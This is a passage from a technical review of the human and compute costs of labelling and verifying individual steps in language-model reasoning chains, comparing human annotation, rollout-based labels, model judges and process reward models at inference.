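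As models make fewer errors, the ceiling of 1/p on the expected number of labels rises, and the number grows more nearly linearly with chain length. As models become more reliable, developers may well let them write longer chains. If chains grow from 100 to 1,000 steps while the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of labels rises from 63 to 632, in proportion to length.

The error rate probably rises along a chain. *ProJudge* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge solutions in several subjects, reports that reasoning errors are more frequent in later steps. If so, a labeller has to judge nearly every step of a short chain, and stopping at the first error saves work only on longer ones.

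Current reasoning models pose a more serious problem because they often go back and correct themselves. A labeller who stops at the first error doesn't find out whether the model later fixed it. To judge the whole chain, someone has to keep reading, so the ceiling of 1/p no longer applies.

### One mark, many labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had used a similar rule about six months before PRM800K appeared, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They gave annotators a school arithmetic problem from the GSM8K dataset, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A program then marked all earlier steps as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect.

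The training set has 9,856 step labels, but they come from a single human judgement on each of 1,560 solutions. As the chain length T grows, a solution gets more labels but still needs only one judgement. Neither count measures the work of reading and thinking.

Uesato and colleagues had a small budget. To focus on hard problems, they labelled only those where the model's most common answer was wrong, with three solutions each. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed the entry test, which required finding the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. A fifth of the problems were each labelled by two annotators, and the researchers dropped the work of four people who often disagreed with the others, which removed 21% of the data. They also asked annotators to correct each mistaken step, but gave this up because they couldn't specify the task precisely enough. These overheads add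 to the cost per label, but nothing in the records suggests that they grow with the length of the chain.

On the training problems, two annotators chose the same first error 92% of the time, although the researchers warn that this figure is slightly inflated because they had used the same problems to filter annotators. For the final evaluation, annotators checked whether all the reasoning was sound in solutions with correct final answers. They agreed 87% of the time, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance, and the chance-corrected measure was only 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear-cut mistake, while a faulty step in a solution with the right answer is subtler. A single labeller is therefore least reliable on the chains that need all T labels.

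*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) describes another data set that used the first-error rule, with at least three annotators per chain. For each task, the researchers chose 255 chains with wrong answers and 45 with correct ones, to get as many mistakes as possible from limited human work. This selection also reduces the work under the first-error rule, so the average work per chain in this data set would underestimate the work needed to check a correct chain.

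### Ten minutes per step

The most detailed record of labelling hours comes from olympiad proofs. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. The models divided their own solutions into 1,860 steps, an average of 9.3 per solution. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators could consult official solutions and use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

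An average solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and the longest took up to four hours. At that average, 200 solutions take 510 hours, consistent with the researchers' reported total of "over 500 hours". The first grading took about ten minutes per step, and the reviews raised this to more than 16 minutes per step.

Annotators judged every step, even after the first error. They had to mark a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic was sound. In all, they marked 780 steps as incorrect. The accuracy figures that Pandit and colleagues publish for model verifiers imply that 42 of the 200 solutions had no errors. If annotators had stopped at the first error, they would have labelled at most 1,080 correct steps and 158 first errors, a third fewer steps than they did. Their hours would probably have fallen by less than a third, because a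 step that plainly relies on an error is quick to reject.

These figures also allow a rough test of the formula for first-error labelling. If 21% of solutions with 9.3 steps are entirely correct, the implied error rate is about 15% per step, and the formula predicts 5.1 labels per solution. Based on the records, the actual number is at most 6.2. It might exceed the prediction, because the models tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps.

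Rollouts couldn't have replaced the annotators on most of this material, since 78.5% of the samples are open-ended and have no short answer to compare with a key. Model judges did better, but not well enough to replace them either. GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and caught 79% of the incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the strongest open PRMs, caught only 22% of the incorrect ones.

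The researchers also tried majority voting on up to 16 judgements from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, and found no meaningful improvement. Longer reasoning in a single judgement helped much more. This counts against the voting schemes derived earlier, which rely on judgements making independent errors.

### Does a later step take longer to check?

No published study appears to have timed human labellers step by step, so nobody knows how labelling time changes along a chain. There is reason to expect it to rise, because later steps have more earlier material to refer to. The *Hard2Verify* guidelines require annotators to check that an earlier result applies wherever a proof uses it. If step 30 claims that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the annotator has to go back to the first case and check whether its argument also works for the second.

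Even a small increase would matter on long chains. If step t takes a + bt seconds, a complete check takes

aT + bT(T + 1)/2

seconds. Let a be 30 and b be 1, so that each step takes one second longer than the step before. Ten steps then take 6 minutes, 100 take just over 2 hours, and 1,000 take 147 hours. Without the increase, 1,000 steps would take a little over 8 hours.

First-error labelling still limits the average checking time, but the limit is more sensitive to the error rate. For long chains, the average approaches a/p + b/p². With the same values of a and b, cutting the generator's error rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise this average from 17 minutes to nearly 13 hours, a factor of 46.

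Difficulty seems to slow annotators down. The annotators for *ProcessBench* (2024) only had to find errors in existing solutions, but they worked more slowly and less accurately when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Harder problems also usually needed more annotators to reach agreement, and the researchers discarded any solution on which five annotators couldn't agree.

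Times from other projects fit this pattern, although the tasks are too different for a proper comparison. In *ROSCOE* (2022), experts took just over two and a half minutes to rate a short chain of reasoning. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), the average was six minutes per response. The olympiad proofs, with only about nine steps each, took 90 minutes.

Length and difficulty are hard to separate, because *ProJudge* also reports that harder problems lead to solutions with more steps. In a plot of labelling time against length, time could therefore rise faster than the number of steps even if a step's position had no effect. A better test would time people on short and long solutions to the same problems. The released PRM800K data could support a first attempt, since they include the total time for each solution. But each total also covers any alternative steps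 the labeller rated, and there are no times for individual steps.

Cost records don't settle the question either. In *MathDebugger* (2025), 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers spent two months annotating a set of mathematical questions and answers, at a cost of about $50,000. Their work included diagnosing faulty questions as well as finding the earliest error in each wrong answer, so the total doesn't give a cost per step.

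Current chains are far longer than most that people have labelled. *Step-Tagging* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 95 steps on MATH problems and 469 on problems from AIME, an American competition. GPT-4o-mini took about 0.85 seconds to annotate each step, whether the chains averaged 14 steps or 469.

A person would need about five hours to label 469 steps at the rate in the PRM800K record described above (about 40 seconds per label), and 76 hours at the *Hard2Verify* rate for first grading. The second figure is probably too high, because the AIME steps average only 28 tokens, while a step in an olympiad proof may contain a whole argument. Both figures assume that a person works as fast and as carefully on step 400 as on step 4.

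## Automatic step labels: controlled comparisons of cost

If a person needs hours to check one long chain, nobody can label a large training set of long chains by hand. Many researchers therefore have models produce the step labels, usually with rollouts. According to *SCAN* (2025), the two main problems with this method are that it uses a lot of computing power and that many of its labels are wrong. Several teams have run different labelling methods on the same solutions and published the costs. Most of these solutions have between 5 and 15 steps, so the results show the cost at that length much better than they show how cost grows with length.

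### Math-Shepherd

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer". Two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH, and the researchers removed duplicates. Another model, called the completer, then wrote N = 8 rollouts from the end of each step. The step's soft label is the share of rollouts that reached the known answer, and its hard label is 1 if any did and 0 otherwise.

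Suppose one of eight continuations from the wrong line 5 of the algebra solution corrects the error and reaches 14. Line 5 then gets a hard label of 1, the same as a correct line, but a soft label of 1/8. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because these were simpler to implement, and they found no substantial difference in performance between the two kinds of label.

The result was about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. Wang and colleagues don't give a token count, but the solution lengths allow an estimate. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, put the average solution in Math-Shepherd and PRM800K at six or seven steps, with 32 to 46 tokens per step. With 6.5 steps of 40 tokens, the formula for rollouts from every step gives about 19 million rollouts and 2.5 billion generated tokens, 22 times as many as the solutions themselves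 contain. If the 440,000 solutions had 100 steps each, they would be 15 times as long, but labelling them would take about 700 billion tokens, 280 times as many.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method "demands a lot of computing resources", but say that it costs much less than human annotation. This is plausible for solutions of six or seven steps but may not hold for long ones. At 40 seconds per label, as in the PRM800K record, and an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a human label costs 33 cents at any chain length. The average rollout label takes 160(T − 1) tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, a rollout label becomes more expensive than a human one at about 53 steps. With a model that costs 1% as much per token, this happens at about 5,200 steps. If people take longer per label on long chains, the crossover comes later.

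To test the labels, the researchers judged 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. The published labels came from a 7-billion-parameter completer with N = 8, so this figure doesn't apply to them. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer that hadn't trained on the test questions gave clearly worse ones. Hard labels became less accurate when N rose above 4, which Wang and colleagues attribute to wrong steps being labelled correct, but soft labels moved closer to the human judgements as N grew.

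### OmegaPRM and the 75-fold saving

OmegaPRM, the binary-search method of Luo and colleagues, also reuses its rollouts. Math-Shepherd doesn't use a rollout again after a program has compared its answer with the key. OmegaPRM stores each question's rollouts in a tree, where solutions with the same opening lines share a branch. It can then search a stored rollout that has a wrong answer, so the model doesn't have to write a new chain.

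The method prefers rollouts with wrong answers that start from a prefix with a high success rate, because the model should have been able to avoid these mistakes. It also penalises length by multiplying a rollout's score by 0.9 for every 500 tokens, which gives a factor of 0.35 at 5,000 tokens and 0.0002 at 40,000. A separate bonus for rarely visited parts of the tree partly offsets this, but the rule was clearly not designed for very long chains.

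Using the same computing budget for each method, Luo and colleagues generated 15 million data points with OmegaPRM and 200,000 with step-by-step labelling. They describe this as a 75-fold improvement in efficiency. Each data point is a question, a partial solution and a label, rather than a fully checked chain.

Binary search can explain only a small part of the difference. The researchers aimed to divide each solution into 16 pieces. Binary search needs about four tests to find the first error among 16 pieces, while labelling every piece needs 15. If each test uses eight rollouts and the error is equally likely to be in any piece, binary search generates about 16 times as many tokens as the chain contains, compared with 60 times for labelling every piece. Binary search therefore reduces both calls and tokens by a factor of about four.

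The remaining factor of about 19 must come from reusing rollouts and from how data points are counted. Step-by-step labelling uses eight rollouts for each data point. To produce 75 times as many points from rollouts of similar length, OmegaPRM has to get about nine points from each rollout. Nearly all of its points must therefore get their labels from tests on other prefixes. Points from the same tree also share much of their text, so 15 million of them are probably less useful for training a PRM than 15 million separate examples would be. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of them.

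Someone checking one particular chain gains the factor of four but benefits little from the reuse, because a tree of alternative solutions doesn't show where that chain went wrong.

The factor of four depends on the number of pieces, which is 16 for an average solution. Luo and colleagues set the length of a piece to a sixteenth of the average solution, so if solutions were longer, the pieces would be longer too and the number of tests would stay the same. If the pieces kept their length instead, a solution ten times as long would have 160 of them, and the search would need seven or eight tests instead of 159.

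OmegaPRM also uses compute before any labelling starts. A model attempted each of the 12,000 training questions 32 times, or 384,000 attempts in total, and the researchers dropped every question that the model always or never answered correctly. This reduces the number of wrong labels but also removes the hardest questions, which tend to have the longest solutions.

### Three searches on the same 800 solutions

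The most useful cost measurement comes from *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), in which Sun, Du and colleagues present a method called EpicPRM. They searched for the first error in each of 800 solutions with wrong answers in three ways. Sequential search tests the steps in order and stops at the first that fails. Binary search starts in the middle. Both used a fixed 48 rollouts per test. Adaptive search is a binary search that varies its starting point and the number of rollouts. The first three columns of figures are the published totals, and the others follow from them by division.

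| Search | Positions tested | Rollouts | Tokens generated | Positions per solution | Rollouts per position | Tokens per rollout | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.67 million | 5.3 | 50 | 365 | 95,800 |
| Binary | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.52 million | 3.3 | 51 | 318 | 53,200 |
| Adaptive | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.30 million | 3.2 | 28 | 388 | 34,100 |

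The solutions in this data set average about 10 steps, mostly of 25 to 50 tokens, so a typical chain has a few hundred tokens. To find the first error in a 375-token chain, sequential search generates about 256 times as many tokens as the chain contains. Binary search generates about 142 times as many, and adaptive search about 91 times as many, or 34,100 tokens.

At this length, binary search tests only 38% fewer positions than sequential search, because sequential search already stops after 5.3 steps on average and a binary search through ten steps still needs three or four tests. The saving on longer chains would depend on where the first error is. If it stays just past the middle, sequential search needs about 53 tests for 100 steps and 526 for 1,000, compared with about 7 and 10 for binary search. But if it stays near step 5, sequential search still needs about five tests on a chain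 of 1,000 steps, and binary search needs ten. Nearly all of these rollouts start close to the beginning, so binary search would generate about 1.7 times as many tokens as sequential search.

Adaptive search generates 36% fewer tokens than binary search, mainly because it uses 28 rollouts per position instead of 51. Sun, Du and colleagues had found that first errors tend to come early on hard problems and late on easy ones, so they moved the first test earlier or later to match, by a quarter of the chain. This reduced the number of positions tested by only 3%, though they expect it to help more on longer solutions. The average rollout became 22% longer, perhaps because the method takes more of its samples on hard problems, where solutions are longer.

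Adaptive search generates 2.8 times fewer tokens than sequential search. Binary search contributes a factor of 1.8, which should rise with the number of steps unless errors come early. The remaining factor of 1.56 comes mostly from taking fewer samples, and nothing in the method makes it rise with the number of steps.

The saving may even fall as solutions get longer. The method starts with 16 rollouts per question and adds more until at least ten have reached the right answer, up to a limit of 72. In the earlier case, where each step succeeds 99% of the time and no mistake can be repaired, ten successes take about 27 rollouts for a solution of 100 steps. At about 200 steps, they would take more than 72, so the method reaches its limit. It therefore uses fewer rollouts than the fixed 48 on short problems but more on long ones.

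We can also use the table to check the assumption that a rollout is as long as the part of the chain it replaces. If it were, with steps of 37.5 tokens, the average rollout would be about 260 tokens in sequential search and 190 in binary search. The measured averages are 365 and 318, close to the length of a whole chain. The instructions allow the completer up to 40 steps, and it may take longer routes or fail to recover after an error. If rollouts don't get shorter towards the end of the chain, labelling every step takes about kT times as many tokens as the chain itself, instead of k(T − 1)/2 times, which roughly doubles the total but still leaves it growing quadratically with the length of the chain.

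Sun, Du and colleagues used the adaptive method to label 50,000 steps, which took four A100 processors about 260 hours. That is 75 processor-seconds per label, almost twice the 40 seconds a person took per label in the PRM800K record. An hour on such a processor usually costs far less than an hour of a skilled labeller's time, so the labels were still cheap, at least for these solutions of about ten steps.

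### Using fewer rollouts per step

EpicPRM's adaptive method sets the number of rollouts according to the question, while Ma and colleagues set it for each step. They start with six rollouts per step and divide them into three groups by length and the model's confidence. They then add rollouts to the group whose success rate is least certain, until the estimate is precise enough or the step has had 32 rollouts.

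Steps with a success rate between 40% and 60% received 20 rollouts on average, while those below 20% received 6.9 and those above 80% received 7.1. This is close to the allocation needed for equally precise estimates. The variance is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the success rate, so a step with a 50% success rate needs 2.8 times as many rollouts as one with a 10% success rate.

Ma and colleagues compare these figures with a fixed 16 rollouts per step, but Wang and colleagues used only eight. Compared with eight, the method of Ma and colleagues uses only about one fewer rollout on a clear step and 12 more on an uncertain one. Whether it uses fewer rollouts overall depends on how many steps are uncertain.

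On long chains, the method may save rollouts on the wrong steps. Correct early steps in these chains often have low success rates, and the method stops soonest when the success rate is low. If the true rate is 10%, seven rollouts all fail 48% of the time, and the soft label is then 0 instead of 0.1.

Sun, Li and colleagues get more information from the same rollouts. They prove that the share of successful rollouts has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate based on one step's rollouts alone, so any improvement has to use other information. Their method, ComMCS, uses information from the next step. The success rate at one step equals the average success rate after the next, weighted by how likely the model is to write each possible next step. An estimate at step 6 therefore contains information about step 5, and combining the two estimates reduces the variance.

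In a simulation, eight rollouts with ComMCS had about the same variance as ten without it, which means 20% fewer rollouts with no extra generation. On MATH problems, the resulting verifier chose the right answer from 32 candidates 2.2 percentage points more often.

Both methods lower k, the number of rollouts per step, without changing the rest of the formula. A verifier that needs 20% fewer rollouts per step uses as much compute on a 112-step chain as it previously used on a 100-step chain.

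### Wrong labels that more rollouts can't correct

Noise in the estimates falls as k rises, but extra rollouts don't remove the false labels that arise when a completer repairs a mistake. Sun, Du and colleagues show a solution where step 6 contains an obvious error, but the completer still reaches the right answer from there. They also examined 1,000 steps from PRM800K and found that some steps people had marked as wrong still led to at least one correct rollout.

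With hard labels, extra rollouts make this problem worse. Suppose the completer repairs a certain mistake in 10% of its rollouts. The wrong step is labelled correct if at least one rollout succeeds, and the chance of that is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight, 81% with 16 and over 99% with 48. This would explain why the accuracy of Math-Shepherd's hard labels fell above N = 4.

A correct step early in a long, hard chain may also have a success rate of 10%. Running more rollouts can't distinguish it from a wrong step with a 10% chance of repair, because they only make the estimate of the success rate more precise, and that rate is the same for both.

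EpicPRM handles this by comparing each success rate with the rate at the start of the question. A step passes if continuing from it gives the completer more than half its original chance of success. (Sun, Du and colleagues weight each rollout by the probability the model assigned to its text, instead of using simple counts.) The threshold is therefore lower for hard questions than for easy ones, and a single lucky repair isn't enough to pass a step on an easy question. But if a completer repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, a wrong step leaves it with about 90% of its original chance and still passes, so the rule would become less effective as completers improve.

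### Rollouts compared with judges and people

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of the Qwen team at Alibaba, compared sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs with 7 billion parameters on labels from rollouts, from a model acting as a judge, and from people. They then tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Each score in the table is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one. The four test sets run roughly from easy to hard.

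| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison, because the questions and solutions are the same and only the labels differ. Rollouts produced the better PRM on school arithmetic, but the judge's labels produced a much better one on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on rollouts accepted only 54% of the correct solutions, compared with 95% for the one trained on the judge's labels, and it found fewer of the errors. If completers often fail on hard problems, rollouts will mark many correct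 steps as wrong, and a PRM trained on them may well become too strict. The last row is less comparable because the human labels came from different solutions, but those labels produced the highest average with the least data.

More rollout data didn't close the gap. In an earlier trial, Zhang and colleagues used about 500,000 questions, with six to eight solutions each and eight rollouts from every step. The PRM scored 40.2, almost identical to its score with 860,000 solutions.

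These results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues, who report that their automatic labels beat PRM800K. The results differ mainly because both teams tested the PRM by having it help choose a final answer from many solutions to the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with eight solutions, the order reversed. Their rollout labels came first with 65.9% of problems right, followed by the judge's labels at 65.3% and the human labels at 64.9%. A simple majority vote without a PRM got 66.2%.

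Labels from rollouts measure the chance of reaching the right answer, so it makes sense that they help predict right answers. They are much less useful for finding faulty reasoning behind a right answer. The Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench has 259 solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error in 1.2% of them, while one trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%. For an overseer who wants to know whether a model's reasoning is sound, this gap matters more than a one-percentage-point difference in final-answer accuracy.

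Sun, Du and colleagues found a similar split with a smaller PRM. When trained on their labels, it scored 35.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 26.6 for Math-Shepherd's labels and 41.1 for PRM800K's. But when the PRM was used to pick the best of 128 solutions from a small Gemma model, their labels gave a better result than PRM800K's, 38.0% to 35.8%.

Zhang and colleagues got their best results by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. In one experiment this left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. For their final models they filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million. Their 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels.

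Filtering increases the number of tokens generated for each remaining label. With critiques of 200 tokens and steps of 40, the rollouts and critiques for a 10-step chain use 41 times as many tokens as the chain itself. If filtering removes half the chains, this doubles to 82 times for each chain that remains. For 1,000-step chains, it is about 8,000 times. The total still grows quadratically with the number of steps because the rollouts are still needed. The share of chains that survive may also fall with length, because the two methods have more steps on which to disagree.

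Zhang and colleagues considered using more than eight rollouts per step, but thought the extra computation might outweigh the benefit. They also tried stricter rules, under which a step needs several successful rollouts to pass, with the same threshold for every question. Every increase in the threshold made the PRM worse, so they recommend passing a step if any rollout succeeds. Sun, Du and colleagues chose a stricter rule, but theirs adjusts to the difficulty of the question.

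### Replacing rollouts with a judge

Unlike rollouts, a judge's critiques don't require computation that grows quadratically with the number of steps. With the lengths assumed earlier, they take five times as many tokens as the chain at any T. But the judge that Zhang and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, has 72 billion parameters and needs roughly ten times as much computation per token as a model with 7 billion. Its critiques therefore take as much computation as about 50 chain-lengths from the smaller model. If the smaller model does the rollouts, labelling a 10-step chain takes 36 chain-lengths, a little less computation than using the judge. At 100 steps the rollouts take 396 chain-lengths, about eight times as much computation as the judge.

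A judge doesn't need an answer key either, but its labels can only be as good as its judgement, apart from what filtering and training add. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct itself scored 61.2 on ProcessBench. With a judge, the cost of improving the labels is the cost of a better judge, and its mistakes can't be caught by comparison with a known answer.

### Labels from the probability of the answer

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, replace the rollouts with a measurement of how each step changes the model's belief about the answer. The model doesn't write out the rest of the solution. It only computes how probable it finds a given answer, first from the question alone and then with the step added. The score of a step is

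[log p(correct | question, step) − log p(correct | question)] − [log p(wrong | question, step) − log p(wrong | question)],

where the second bracket is an average over four wrong answers. Take a single wrong answer, 7, for the algebra problem, and suppose the model initially gives 14 and 7 a probability of 10% each. If a good line raises 14 to 40% and lowers 7 to 5%, the score is log 4 − log 0.5, or about 2.1. If a bad line does the opposite, the score is −2.1.

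On 10,000 solutions from Math-Shepherd, this method took 84% less time than eight rollouts per step and generated 98% fewer tokens. The resulting PRM did better on several tests. It scored 58.8 on PRMBench, compared with 38.8 using rollouts, and the published efficiency figures imply that its ProcessBench score was about a quarter higher.

The gap between 84% and 98% shows why it matters which measure a study reports. The method generates almost no tokens, but the model still spends time reading every step and every candidate answer. The number of generated tokens no longer has a quadratic term, because the model writes wrong answers for the question rather than for each step. The formula assumes that the model reads each step with only the question as context, so the number of tokens read grows linearly. If the model also needs the earlier steps, that number grows quadratically unless a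 cache holds them.

Lee and colleagues found that the scores for the first steps were noisy, because the model is still far from an answer. Their hybrid method uses rollouts for the first step and probabilities for the rest, so the number of generated tokens grows linearly with the length of the chain. It saves 70% of the time and 82% of the generated tokens, and it scored slightly higher on some of the tests.

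The hybrid's token count also supports the earlier finding about the length of rollouts. The hybrid generated 18% as many tokens as full labelling, and the method without rollouts generated 2%, so the first step's rollouts account for about 16% of full labelling's tokens. In solutions of six or seven steps, each step would account for roughly that share if all steps contributed equally. If rollouts got steadily shorter along the chain, the first step would account for about 30%.

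The noise at early steps could be a serious weakness on long chains. After 10 steps out of 1,000, a model that can't guess the answer without working through the problem may assign the right answer almost no probability, and one more correct step will hardly change that. In that case, using rollouts for only the first step wouldn't be enough. If the noisy part grew in proportion to the chain and needed rollouts throughout, the quadratic term would return. Lee and colleagues used short solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH, so their results don't show whether this happens on long chains.

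The method also needs a known answer, as rollouts do, and it scores a correct but redundant step low because the step changes little. Its labels therefore measure progress towards the answer more than correctness. An alternative that measures progress with rollouts takes even more computation than ordinary rollout labels. Lee and colleagues tested a reward that adds the change in a second model's success rate from one step to the next. It needed four more rollouts per step and generated 2.4 times as many tokens in total.

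### Learning step scores without step labels

The approach that takes the least compute uses no step labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method called PRIME that derives a reward for each step from outcome labels alone. PRIME keeps updating the reward model with solutions the generator produces during training. Whether a chain has 10 steps or 1,000, it needs one comparison with the answer key and no extra rollouts from its steps, which removes the quadratic term.

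Zhang and colleagues tested a PRM of this type, EurusPRM. Its first version scored 31.2 on ProcessBench, and the PRM that Wang and colleagues released scored 31.5. The two PRMs differ in more than their labels, but the similar scores suggest that millions of rollouts added little accuracy in this case. Both scored far below the PRM trained on filtered labels, which scored 73.5.

An ordinary ORM can also score steps if it treats each partial solution as complete. Zhang and colleagues scored 38.9 this way with a 72-billion-parameter ORM, close to the 40.1 of their much smaller PRM trained on rollouts. This method needs no step labels, but scoring T partial solutions separately means rereading the earlier steps each time, so without a cache the amount of reading again grows quadratically with T.

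Outcome labels also contain less information per step as chains get longer. When the final answer is wrong, the error could be in any of 10 steps in a short solution or any of 1,000 in a long one. A PRM may therefore need many more long chains to learn which steps cause failures. If the number of chains it needs grows in proportion to T, the total number of tokens in the training chains grows quadratically after all, although developers do this training once, not for every chain that the PRM later checks.

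## Scoring and criticising steps at inference: measured cost against generation

In theory, a PRM that reads the chain once takes little compute at any length, and written critiques take a roughly fixed multiple of the compute used to generate the chain. Several teams have measured both in practice. Most wanted to pick the right answer from many solutions to the same problem, so they usually report the compute for a whole solution or batch, not for each step.

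### One pass through the chain

Zheng and colleagues write the score of step t as σ(f(x, s₁…s_t)), where x is the problem, s₁ to s_t are the steps so far, and σ turns the model's output f into a number between 0 and 1. No score depends on later steps, so one pass is enough to score them all.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) gives processor times for both writing and scoring solutions. Three models, two with 7 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, each wrote 512 solutions to each of 60 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. Writing all 92,160 solutions took about 48 to 60 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). A PRM with 7 billion parameters scored them in about 4 to 6 GPU-hours, or 7% to 13% of the generation time. These are estimates because the researchers didn't log how long each stage took.

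They also estimate times for programming. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote 168,448 programs of about 750 tokens each in 26 to 40 GPU-hours, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 42,496 programs in 2 to 3 GPU-hours. Scoring a program therefore took 20% to 46% as long as writing one. This share is higher than in mathematics mainly because the scorer was larger than the generator. If time is proportional to the number of parameters, a scorer the same size as the generator would take about 12% of the generation time in mathematics and 11% in programming, based on the midpoints of these estimates.

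A model therefore takes eight or nine times as long to write a token as to read one when it processes many solutions together. This ratio is far below the hundreds that Ruf and Detyniecki measured with one request at a time, and closer to the ratio of five in list prices.

The scores distinguished correct from incorrect solutions much better in programming than in mathematics. On the average programming problem, a correct program outscored an incorrect one 87% of the time. In mathematics the figure was 60%, compared with 50% by chance, and on about three in ten problems the score did no better than chance. Dughmi and colleagues used only the PRM's score for the last step, so these figures don't measure how well the PRM located errors.

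In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) report that checking took even less compute relative to generation. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, using 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per problem. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters scored each solution in one pass, using 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations for all 32, or 2% of the operations used to generate them.

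Most of this saving comes from the verifier's size, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters does about 5% as much arithmetic per token as one with 32 billion. The rest comes from giving the verifier less to read. A reasoning model writes a long stretch of thinking followed by a shorter solution, and Montgomery and colleagues removed the thinking before they trained or ran the verifier. The verifier gives the remaining text a single score and doesn't score individual steps. Checking therefore takes no more compute when only the thinking gets longer, but the verifier can't detect errors in the thinking.

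The verifier also selected answers poorly on its own. Choosing the solution it scored highest out of 32 gave the right answer 60.8% of the time, while majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no verifier, got 66.6%. Combining the two gave the best result, 69.1%. The combined method subtracts a penalty of 0.5·ln(N)/(n + 1) from each answer's average score, where N is the number of solutions and n is the number that reached that answer. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times, so the rare answer needs an average score 0.76 higher to be chosen over the common one.

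### One critique for all the steps

A generative verifier can also check a whole chain in one call. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes one such verifier, ThinkPRM, which writes a single long critique that labels each step in order as correct or incorrect. On the algebra solution, it might accept lines 1 to 4, multiply out 2(3x − 7), get 6x − 14 instead of the 6x − 7 in line 5, and label that line incorrect. To score the whole solution, the researchers then ask the model whether the solution is correct and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

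To train it, they had an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, critique solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 critiques that were in the right format, had at most 4,096 tokens and agreed with the human label on every step. They then fine-tuned several reasoning models on these critiques. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter version took an hour and a half on one A100 processor.

The training solutions averaged 9.5 steps and their critiques 1,037 tokens, or about 109 critique tokens per step. At 32 to 46 tokens per solution step, the range Ma and colleagues give for such data, the critiques contain 2.4 to 3.4 tokens for every solution token, less than the ratio of 5 assumed in the formulas. On harder problems from ProcessBench, most of ThinkPRM's critiques had 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

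Reasoning models that had not been fine-tuned often wasted tokens. When the 14-billion-parameter base model reached a correct verdict, it usually used fewer than 3,000 tokens. Token counts for its wrong verdicts were more evenly spread, with a sharp peak at 7,000 to 8,000, where many critiques had started to repeat themselves or to solve the problem from scratch. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, 13% and 19% of its critiques had no usable verdict. Fine-tuning cut both figures to 2.3%, and raised the F1 score from 72.8 to 87.3 on one part and from 67.8 to 85.7 on the other. These scores measure a single verdict on each solution, so they aren't comparable with the ProcessBench scores in the previous section, which measure how well models locate errors.

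Khalifa and colleagues also trained a one-pass PRM from the same base model on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM was trained on about 8,000 labels and scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench. It also did better outside mathematics, by 8% when each verifier helped choose among 32 solutions to graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5% on programming problems.

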